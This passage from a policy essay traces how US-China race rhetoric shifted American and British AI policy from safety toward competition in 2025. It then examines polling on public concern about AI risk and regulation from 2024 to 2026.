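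The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often call it, if each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Racing no longer has that advantage if the winner is likely to lose control of its AI, so *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related result by Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled two firms facing a shared risk of disaster. The firms may race forever if the risk is low but won't if it is high, though hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

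A treaty would need inspectors, and nobody knows whether governments would let them in. Rendall and colleagues accept this, and warn that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They therefore put more hope in joint safety research than in a ban. America could also do safety research alone and publish the results, whatever China did. Critics who treat every alternative to racing as surrender overlook this option, though it wouldn't stop a government determined to build superintelligence first.

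### Who gained from the race argument?

Safety advocates who talked about China got some of what they wanted. Officials worried about advanced AI helped write the chip controls of October 2022, which are probably the most forceful AI policy that people with such worries have influenced. Talking about China also gave advocates common ground with politicians who had no interest in extinction risk. In a statement defending Anthropic's record, Amodei said that his company and the Trump administration both wanted America to secure its lead in AI.

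But the same argument could justify the opposite policy. Transformer describes how some of Trump's advisers, who doubted that AGI was close, decided that winning meant getting the world to use American technology. On that view, selling chips to China could help America win. The government later allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. The H200 is a much better chip than the H20, which Amodei had wanted to ban.

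Opponents of regulation used the argument too. According to Lawfare, advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Lawfare article objects that AI development, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that knowledge about AI spreads quickly as people copy and distil it, which is also a problem for anyone hoping to keep a two-year lead.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just after the White House had published a plan to win the AI race. A Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

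Amodei and those who agreed with him were only partly to blame for this, since Zuckerberg and Andreessen had used China to argue against regulation without their help. But when Amodei called the China objection to safety laws "absolutely correct", he conceded his opponents' main point in return for a plan that depended on Congress acting later. The export controls he won were also easier to undo than a law, because officials could loosen them without Congress. In 2026, Amodei wrote that export controls and transparency laws "are not enough", but that they had seemed to be all that was possible.

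## Governments move from safety to competition, February to July 2025

Between February and July 2025, the American and British governments stopped treating safety as the main subject of AI policy. Both kept testing whether models could help with weapons and hacking, but they described and justified the work differently. Officials talked about adversaries and leading in AI. They rarely named China as the reason for a change, and DeepSeek even less often.

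### The Paris summit

On 10 and 11 February France hosted the "AI Action Summit", the third in a series that had begun with the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park. France had chosen the name in 2024, before R1 existed. According to Euronews (2025), the earlier summits had focused more on AI's potential harms, while France made clear it was "open for business". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that some side events covered loss of human control, but the leaders preferred to talk about speeding up AI.

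J.D. Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Later in the speech he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Most of his objections to regulation had little to do with foreign rivals. He suspected that big companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, and he complained about European rules on misinformation and privacy.

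Vance warned against "cheap tech" that authoritarian governments subsidise and export, such as CCTV cameras and 5G equipment, and told his audience to distrust deals that seemed too good to be true. He did not name China or DeepSeek, whose free chatbot had topped Apple's American app store two weeks earlier. DW apparently connected the warning to DeepSeek, since its report covered his remarks directly after discussing the stock market.

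Vance said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but the dangers he described came mainly from abroad. He accused authoritarian governments of using stolen AI for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes, and promised to keep adversaries from getting AI "capabilities that threaten all of our people". Near the end of the speech, he recalled holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones. This comparison makes misuse a reason to compete with China, but does not address the worry that nobody will be able to control AI.

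American business groups welcomed the speech, which Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called a "much-needed paradigm shift". President Emmanuel Macron also wanted to cut red tape, DW reported, but he thought AI still needed some regulation.

### Who signed the declaration

Nearly 60 countries signed the summit's declaration, including China but not the United States or Britain. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists priorities such as wider access to AI, good jobs and lower energy use. In one short paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits and promised to keep working on AI's risks to "information integrity". They did not mention weapons or loss of control. The Council of the European Union (2025) had sent the text to national delegations by 7 February, four days before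 Vance spoke, so his speech cannot have caused the omission.

The United States gave no reasons for refusing to sign, but the Law Gazette thought they were the opposite of Britain's. A British spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was hard to tell what in the text the British government disagreed with. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that Britain might be signalling to markets and trading partners more than changing its policy. In July the minister Twycross (2025) repeated Britain's official explanation and said the government still intended to legislate on AI.

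The refusals are therefore poor evidence that either government cared less about catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, also urged countries not to sign, because it found the text vague and unambitious. China's signature is equally poor evidence of its views on risk, since the text required almost nothing of signatories on safety.

In the best-known complaint that the Paris summit had neglected safety, Dario Amodei called it a "missed opportunity". His first priority for the next summit was keeping democracies ahead in the AI race, followed by the risks of AI and the coming economic disruption. Anthropic asked governments to prepare for that disruption by starting to measure AI's effects on work.

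At the Paris summit, risk was no longer at the top of the agenda for heads of government discussing AI. The summit did not repeal any safety rules, because the earlier summits had not made any. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that the only binding promise in the Bletchley declaration was to meet again.

### Britain's institute changes its name

On 14 February Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told the Munich Security Conference that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He also wanted democracies to work together to keep their leadership in AI.

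In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". The release lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and excludes bias and freedom of speech. It does not mention loss of control, which Kyle had discussed at length in Munich, so someone who read only the release would think the institute had given up more than it had.

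In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. His account is mostly fair, although the institute's original 2023 plan included AI's effects on society.

The government also gave the institute new work. A criminal misuse team would join the Home Office in studying crimes involving AI, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory to assess frontier AI's scientific abilities. Kyle ordered the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and said in Munich that Britain would share the results with its allies but not publish them.

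That last instruction is the change most likely to be connected to DeepSeek. Kyle told Parliament that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously but that the institute had to scrutinise every country's models. In Munich, however, he mentioned DeepSeek only as an example of how suddenly innovation can happen.

In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It warned that such systems bring security risks themselves. Kyle had described the partnership as a way to assess AI, which is different from deploying it, though the same officials may end up doing both. By 2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office and still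 described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

### What companies asked the White House for

The White House invited comments on the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January, and the leading developers sent theirs in March. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes several of these submissions.

OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was small and shrinking. It argued that state AI laws could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy, and asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models.

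Anthropic also supported strengthening American "dominance", but wanted federal agencies to be able to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system". It pointed out that R1 would answer questions about biological weapons. OpenAI and Google used the race to argue for fewer rules, while Anthropic used it to argue for more government testing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* correctly treats all three as examples of the industry adopting the language of national security, but obscures this difference.

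The companies' positions had changed substantially. Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, but in May 2025 he told them he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In the week before the Paris summit, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons, and two of its executives wrote that "democracies should lead" in AI.

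They also had money at stake. The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* points out that Scale AI, the company behind January's "AI war" advertisement, had already won Defense Department contracts worth nearly $250 million. One of its managing directors, Michael Kratsios, became Trump's science adviser and led the office that drafted the Action Plan.

### The American institute becomes CAISI

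Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early February. In April Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, criticised Trump's cuts to federal agencies and worried about further cuts at NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute. She defended public research on competitive grounds, saying the administration was "actively sabotaging our leadership" in AI, according to TechTarget's *Policymakers weigh U.S.-China AI competition after DeepSeek*.

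On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, and said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never been able to limit them, because companies let it test their models voluntarily and it could not stop a release.

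Carvao (2025), at Harvard, found the wording somewhat contradictory because Lutnick also promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to national standards. At a gala that evening, Lutnick called CAISI a place where people would go "voluntarily". Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) describes Trump as closing the old institute, but the official statement describes a reform, and CAISI stayed inside NIST.

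| | Britain's AI Security Institute | America's CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work that continued | Tests for weapons and hacking risks, research on loss of control | Voluntary agreements with developers, tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Subjects excluded or missing | Bias and freedom of speech | Loss of control is not in the published mandate |
| New work | Criminal misuse, models from any country | Adversaries' models, hidden backdoors, opposition to foreign regulation |
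| Staff and budget | No figures in the announcement | No figures in the announcement |
| China or DeepSeek | DeepSeek mentioned, but not as a reason | Only "adversaries" |

CAISI's mandate changed more than that of its British counterpart. Biden's government had created the body to find dangers in AI. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that fits hacking better than the possibility that a future system might escape human control. He also told it to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which meant opposing some foreign attempts to limit AI's dangers.

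CAISI could still test American models, and the order to look for flaws in adversaries' systems led it to evaluate DeepSeek that September.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. It opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this to the space race. The plan names China repeatedly, including in a recommendation to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. But it presents the race as a general contest for economic and military advantage, not as a response to a particular Chinese model.

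The plan did not reinstate the requirements in Biden's order that developers test their models and report large training runs. It directed agencies to find and remove rules that held AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give that state AI-related funding. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. None of those three subjects is a catastrophic risk, and the plan kept or added safety work on several catastrophic risks.

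| Subject | What the plan recommended | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations | CAISI should test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and weapons | Dangers in American models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have |
| Interpretability | The Pentagon's DARPA should lead work on understanding and controlling models | Armed forces cannot rely on systems that behave unpredictably |
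| Biosecurity | Federally funded researchers should buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers | AI could help people make dangerous pathogens |
| Chip controls | Officials should enforce controls better, perhaps using chips that can report their location | Adversaries should not get advanced computing power |

The plan's reasons for supporting evaluations and interpretability are clear examples of absorption. Safety researchers had wanted both for years to learn whether AI was safe to build, but the plan called for them so that America could anticipate its enemies and use AI in its own defence. The research might be just as useful either way. The biosecurity proposal is a weaker example, because it would mainly restrict American laboratories and makes sense whether or not China is a rival.

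It was unclear how much of the plan would be carried out. It consisted of instructions to agencies and came with no funding of its own. The administration had also both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April and withdrew Biden's worldwide licensing rule in May. In July, nine days before the plan appeared, Nvidia announced that the government had agreed to let it sell the H20 to China again.

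### Do rivals drop safeguards together?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that race rhetoric makes both countries less safe. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should win first and regulate later, because each month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could. If every government reasons this way, each removes safeguards for fear that the others will, and all face the resulting dangers.

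According to Abiri, the belief makes sense only if a lead gained through deregulation lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by being first outweighs the dangers of hasty deployment.

To support the first point, Abiri cites how quickly America's lead shrank despite its far greater resources. American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, while Chinese companies attracted $9.3 billion. Yet on Chatbot Arena, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

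The MMLU figure exaggerates the change, because the best models were close to the maximum score and their results could not differ much. In any case, a short lead can support the opposite conclusion. If China is only a few months behind, someone who fears a Chinese victory will think even a three-month delay for testing is dangerous. Abiri's argument therefore depends on his other two points.

Abiri relies partly on studies of environmental regulation to address whether rules slow innovation. Those studies find that such regulation usually has little effect on competitiveness. This is suggestive, but car makers facing pollution limits are not in a race where months may matter. His third point is stronger. An American model that is rushed out and can help design a pathogen endangers Americans immediately, and rivals may have the same ability within months. Abiri believes that each country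 permanently gives up safety for an advantage that soon disappears.

The evidence that China also loosened its rules to compete is weaker. Abiri cites its July 2023 rules for chatbots, which dropped a proposed licensing system and a requirement that answers be accurate, but kept security assessments and political controls. Chinese officials made those changes when they thought the country was behind, well before Trump's deregulation. In the spring of 2025, while the US government was removing rules, China added labelling requirements for AI-generated content. Abiri says the evidence about the Chinese government's intentions is circumstantial. Fear of a rival probably weakened rules in both countries at different times, but the record from 2025 does not show the two governments reacting to each other's deregulation.

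Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also criticise race rhetoric, but they think AI safety groups are part of the problem. Their example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later devised methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, and set a much lower target for designers.

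AI has no agreed limit of that kind. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and safety groups have used the race with China and speculation about extinction to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that this has helped bring unreliable AI into military systems. They are right that a test means little until someone decides what counts as failing it. CAISI's mandate lists risks to test for but sets no level at which a model is too dangerous. Khlaaf and West's point is harder to apply to loss of control, because engineers have no accident record from which to calculate a limit.

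### The case for light regulation

On 8 April, at a House hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described a "nightmare scenario" in which America lets China's technology and standards dominate worldwide. If that is the main danger, rules that slow American companies make the country less safe. R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* (2025) summarises his conclusion that China wins if "fear-based policies" hold back American AI.

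Thierer's main evidence was the internet. In the 1990s a Republican Congress and a Democratic president agreed to regulate it lightly, and American companies came to dominate it. Europe regulated more and, he said, struggled to produce any notable technology companies. When asked whether investment or permissive rules mattered more, he said America needed both, but that permissive rules attracted the investment.

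He was particularly worried about the nearly 1,000 AI proposals before state and local governments, and supported a freeze on state AI laws. He also wanted more open-source AI, more energy and more foreign researchers, including Chinese students who would stay. His plan still addressed some risks, and he wanted agencies to have enough money to deal with AI's cybersecurity problems.

R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* calls the "DeepSeek moment" a wake-up call because Chinese dominance would threaten free speech, privacy and civil rights as well as American profits. Abiri's argument does not remove this risk, because even if leads are short, it may matter which country's models most people use.

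The comparison with Europe is less persuasive. Regulation may explain only part of the difference, because American companies also had a larger single market and much more venture capital. DeepSeek also caught up despite China's security checks and political censorship, which counts against the view that regulation decides who leads. Thierer could answer that Beijing had loosened its rules in 2023 to help its companies, which suggests that Chinese officials also thought regulation slowed companies down.

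Thierer's case is strongest against hundreds of conflicting state laws, which would burden small companies most. It is weaker against a single federal requirement to test whether the few most powerful models can help people make weapons, because the leading developers were already voluntarily letting the government run such tests and were still releasing new models every few months.

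## Did the public worry less about AI after DeepSeek?

Americans do not seem to have worried less about AI after DeepSeek released R1. They were about as concerned in March 2025 as they had been in December, and more concerned by June. The officials who stopped talking about safety that spring were not following public opinion. Most Americans wanted their country to stay ahead in AI, but large majorities also wanted safety rules, and many people held both views.

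### Fear of extinction before and after R1

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". One poll ended on 3 December 2024, seven weeks before R1's release. YouGov asked again from 5 to 7 March 2025, about five weeks after Nvidia's shares fell, and at the end of June (YouGov, 2025).

| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned about extinction | Expect AI's effects on society to be negative | Expect them to be positive |
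| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 34% | 35% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% | 30% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% | 26% |

Concern about extinction hardly changed around the time of DeepSeek's release and rose later, after general pessimism had already risen. The share of people who wanted AI to be "much more regulated" rose from 34% to 41% between December and March, while the share who wanted it "somewhat more regulated" fell from 34% to 30%. Some of the change may therefore have come from people who already favoured regulation and began to feel more strongly about it.

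People worried more about several other dangers of AI than about extinction. In YouGov's full March results, 14% were very concerned about extinction, compared with 58% about deepfakes, 53% about privacy, 48% about jobs and 42% about harmful weapons. YouGov asked about 15 such dangers, but did not ask about losing to China.

The extinction question is also ambiguous. Some people may say they are concerned because they think AI is likely to kill everyone, and others because it would be terrible however unlikely it is, so it is hard to know what 37% means. This ambiguity matters less for the trend, as long as people understood the question in much the same way each time.

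YouGov's figures from 2023 are higher, but it designed those polls differently. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 adults about extinction just after a question on pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints that this might have influenced the answers, YouGov ran a new poll of 1,000 people. It listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and asked only people who had not called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were. Both polls found 46% concerned. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023), a stand-alone question asked that November, found 43%, and YouGov (2024) found 39% in March 2024.

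These numbers suggest that fear of extinction faded during 2023 and 2024, before R1 was released, as public argument about it also faded. The fall could be smaller than it looks because the polls differed, although the two from April 2023 agreed despite their differences.

In the second of the April 2023 polls, only 43% said they were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, fewer than said they were concerned about AI causing it. These answers are inconsistent, since extinction by AI is one way for the human race to end. Naming a specific danger seems to make people more concerned about it, so a poll about AI risk probably exaggerates how much people think about the subject at other times.

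### How much of the change could be chance?

The rise from 36% of 1,110 people in December to 37% of 1,132 people in March is too small to distinguish from chance. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give some answer, the standard error, a measure of how far the result is likely to be from the truth by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is 1.44 percentage points for December and 1.43 for March.

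The standard error of the difference between the two polls is √(1.44² + 1.43²), or about 2.0 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 4.0 points, so the true change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of three points to a rise of five.

The real margin is wider because YouGov weights its answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample resembles the population. In March the weights ranged from 0.05 to 6.06, averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 0.921. A common approximation is to multiply the margin by √(1 + 0.921²), or 1.36. If December's weights varied as much, the margin for the change is 5.4 points, and the change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about four points to a rise of about six. Concern about extinction did not collapse after R1, but a small fall is consistent with these two polls.

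The rise in people expecting negative effects on society, from 34% to 40%, is just outside that margin, as is the increase in concern about extinction from March to June. Neither would be very convincing alone, because a company that asks dozens of questions will see some answers move this far by chance. The 13-point rise in pessimism between December and June is much too large to be explained by chance.

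This arithmetic assumes a random sample, but YouGov draws its respondents from people who signed up to take surveys. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes all such polls because they can be badly biased. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked the same question of a panel it had recruited at random, the figure was 3%. A bias that stays the same from poll to poll largely cancels out in a comparison, so YouGov's figures are better evidence of how opinion changed than of how many Americans fear extinction.

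### Larger and more representative surveys

Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charitable funders, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 for its Pulse project. It had run a similar survey from July to September 2024. It published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers consider AI a serious threat to humanity, so neither the group nor its audience is neutral about the subject.

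Between the two surveys, the share of respondents who worried "only a little bit" about AI's effects on their lives and on society fell from 41% to 37%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 27% to 29%. Most of the 2025 sample still worried only a little (37%) or not at all (19%).

Rethink Priorities summarised the change as a "probability of superiority" of .51. This is the chance that a person picked at random from the 2025 survey is more worried than one picked at random from the 2024 survey, with a tie usually counted as half. It would be .50 if nothing had changed, and 1 if everyone in 2025 were more worried than everyone in 2024.

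A probability of superiority of .51 is a small change. If people could answer only "worried" or "not worried", it would mean that the worried share had risen by two percentage points, since the probability of superiority would be 0.5 plus half the change in that share. The 95% interval that Rethink Priorities gives, .50 to .52, would run from no change to a rise of four points. By contrast, the comparison between April 2023 and early 2025 gave .59, equivalent to a rise of 18 points.

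This is stronger evidence that worry did not fall, because the sample was about five times as large as YouGov's. However, the two surveys were at least four months apart, and Trump's election came between them. DeepSeek could have reduced people's worry slightly while something else increased it.

Rethink Priorities also asked about half the 2025 sample to rate several opinions on AI from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The opinion that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. The opinion that developers should speed up AI to gain its benefits, rather than concentrate on its risks, averaged −0.3. Support for speeding up had risen very slightly since 2024, as one would expect if the race argument had persuaded a few people. Rethink Priorities still expected more than two-thirds of adults to prefer the statements about risk.

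The share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life also changed little around the release, according to a long-running Pew Research Center question (*Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 2026).

| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
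| 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

The large jump came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous. Nothing comparable happened after DeepSeek.

One poll series shows less worry in 2025. Gallup (2026), polling with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Much of the time between the 2023 and 2025 polls came before R1's release, so the drop does not show that DeepSeek reassured anyone. Respondents could also say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, as 52% did in 2026, and people can move in or out of that middle answer without changing their minds much.

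### What voters knew about DeepSeek and thought about China

DeepSeek was much less well known among voters than among investors and politicians. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,076 registered voters from 13 to 15 February 2025, less than three weeks after the market fall. The survey was for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants more government oversight of AI. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 57% of voters had never heard of DeepSeek, and another 26% had heard of it but did not know much about it. Only 19% had never heard of ChatGPT.

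In the same poll, 74% of voters said they were very or somewhat concerned that China's rapid advances in AI could threaten American security. At least 31% of voters must have been concerned about Chinese AI without having heard of DeepSeek, since 57% had not heard of it. Some of them may have noticed the news but forgotten the name. Others probably distrusted China in general and extended that distrust to AI.

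The questions also encouraged concern. Before asking about security, ARI told people that China's latest models were now "on par with" American ones. The answer choices gave two reasons to be worried and one option for people who were not. Before asking about chip exports, ARI explained that China relied on American-designed chips, and 72% then agreed that the United States should restrict sales. Even so, 47% of the voters were optimistic about their country's ability to compete in technology, while 34% were concerned.

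Concern about China did not make these voters want less regulation. On AI chatbots, 58% were more worried that the government would do too little, and 24% that it would do too much.

Issues & Insights, a conservative-leaning website run by former editors of Investor's Business Daily, commissioned the earliest poll after the market fall, conducted from 29 to 31 January. Its *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* reported that 60% of 1,478 adults were concerned that China might overtake the United States in AI, and that 54% wanted the government to invest more to keep up. The site presented this as a rare case of Americans wanting more government spending. Asked to choose their greatest worry about AI from a list that did not include loss of human control, 24% chose misinformation, 22% national security and 21% jobs.

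Neither poll shows that DeepSeek made people more worried about China, because neither pollster had asked the same questions before. The best evidence of earlier opinion comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), another advocacy group that favours regulation. It surveyed 1,228 people from 19 to 21 January, as DeepSeek was releasing R1 but almost a week before most Americans could have heard about it.

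When AIPI asked which goal mattered more in AI policy, 52% chose keeping powerful models away from America's enemies and 27% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Americans were therefore already wary of foreign rivals before R1 became famous. AIPI also asked how the United States should keep its lead over China, and 45% chose export controls and security requirements, while 25% chose subsidies and limited regulation. Many Americans accepted that there was a race but not the conclusion that Andreessen's firm and others drew from it.

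RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 adults that spring. RAND, a think tank, does much of its work for the American government, but it paid for this study from its own income and philanthropic gifts. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more, and 37% rated it 10. The figures for concern about Chinese leadership were almost identical.

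People who knew more about AI thought American leadership in it mattered more, but they were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND concluded that this worry came from people's views of China in general, not of AI. Many voters feared Chinese AI without having heard of DeepSeek, which fits that conclusion.

RAND also concluded that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a race America must win, which is a stronger claim than its questions support. Nearly everyone likes the idea of their country leading in an important technology, and RAND did not ask what respondents would give up for that lead.

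### Speed or safety?

In a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), Gallup asked about the tradeoff between safety rules and faster AI development. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Most Democrats (88%) and Republicans (79%) preferred to keep the rules.

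In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have wanted both the lead and the rules. SCSP, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of his national commission on AI, argues for outcompeting China. It had little reason to look for support for slower development, which makes the result more believable.

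Gallup's wording still favoured safety. People had to choose between "maintaining" rules, which sounds like leaving things as they are, and reducing them. The rules also covered data security, which is popular even with people who have never thought about catastrophic risk. Gallup did not tell respondents that China might get ahead while America followed its rules.

In AIPI's polls, support for a policy depended heavily on the alternative offered. AIPI asked people to choose between pairs of policies, including a temporary ban on building AI systems beyond those that already existed. The 2026 figures come from its *AI Toplines* (2026).

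| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban or no regulation of developers | 48% to 18% | 63% to 17% |
| Ban or required safety measures | 20% to 58% | 21% to 66% |
| Required safety measures or no regulation of developers | 73% to 7% | 78% to 8% |

Nearly half of Americans chose a ban in January 2025 when AIPI offered them no milder option, but only a fifth did when they had one. People probably wanted some control over AI companies, not necessarily a ban. The rise to 63% is smaller than it looks, because most of it matches a fall in the share who were unsure, from 34% to 19%. AIPI also changed the wording slightly and surveyed only likely voters in 2026.

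In June 2026 AIPI included part of the race argument in its poll questions. It told people that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies innovate quickly and "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials feared that unreviewed models could threaten national security. Given the choice, 69% preferred more safety review and 19% preferred more attention to AI's opportunities. But AIPI mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks when describing safety review, and gave no comparable list of what America might lose by falling behind.

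Support was 14 points lower for working with other countries on shared safety standards, at 55% to 26%. AIPI had told people that, according to opponents, "adversaries like China" would go on developing AI without restrictions. Mentioning China may have reduced support, but the gap could also reflect the difference between the policies, since many Americans who want their own government to test AI may dislike international agreements on any subject.

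A survey experiment could separate these explanations by asking everyone about the same safety law but telling only a random half that China might take the lead if the law passed. Any large difference between the halves would come from the argument about China. None of the pollsters discussed here ran that test, so their results do not show how many people would give up safety rules after hearing the full race argument.

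YouGov ran a similar test in April 2023, asking about a proposed six-month pause in some AI development. It randomly gave people a plain question, a version that mentioned technology leaders' fears, or a version that added critics' claims about lost social and economic benefits. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. The critics' argument seemed to make almost no difference, but with only about 330 people in each group, a gap of up to seven points could have been chance. An argument about losing to China might also be more persuasive than one about lost benefits.

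### Public opinion in 2026

Americans came to like AI less in 2026 even as they used it more. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Quinnipiac calls randomly chosen phone numbers, so its samples do not have the weakness of YouGov's.

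Pessimism about AI levelled off in YouGov's polls. The share of respondents expecting AI to have negative effects on society was 47% in June 2025, 45% in August 2025 and 46% in a poll finished on 2 April 2026. Demand for regulation continued to grow, with 48% now wanting AI to be much more regulated.

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The 73% is not directly comparable with YouGov's 43% from June 2025, because Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about AI ending the human race. AI incidents in the summer of 2026 may also have raised Quinnipiac's figure.

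That month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Roser notes that 17% in that poll called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

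By then the parties had begun to diverge on AI risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned about this in 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives' concern hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. In another September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

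This could mean that talk of winning crowded out worry about AI among conservatives, whose leaders talked about winning most. It could equally be partisanship, with liberals growing suspicious of a technology that a Republican president was promoting. Either way, Republicans did not become hostile to safety rules. In AIPI's June poll, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported formal safety reviews of advanced models before release.

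## Did lawmakers and journalists pay less attention to AI risk?

In 2025 members of Congress talked about AI mainly as a contest with China. Some also worried about losing control of AI, even at a hearing about beating China. The same year, two states passed laws on catastrophic risk, and the Senate refused to block such laws. Press attention is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have published a count of how often journalists wrote about AI's dangers before and after R1.

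### The April hearing on DeepSeek

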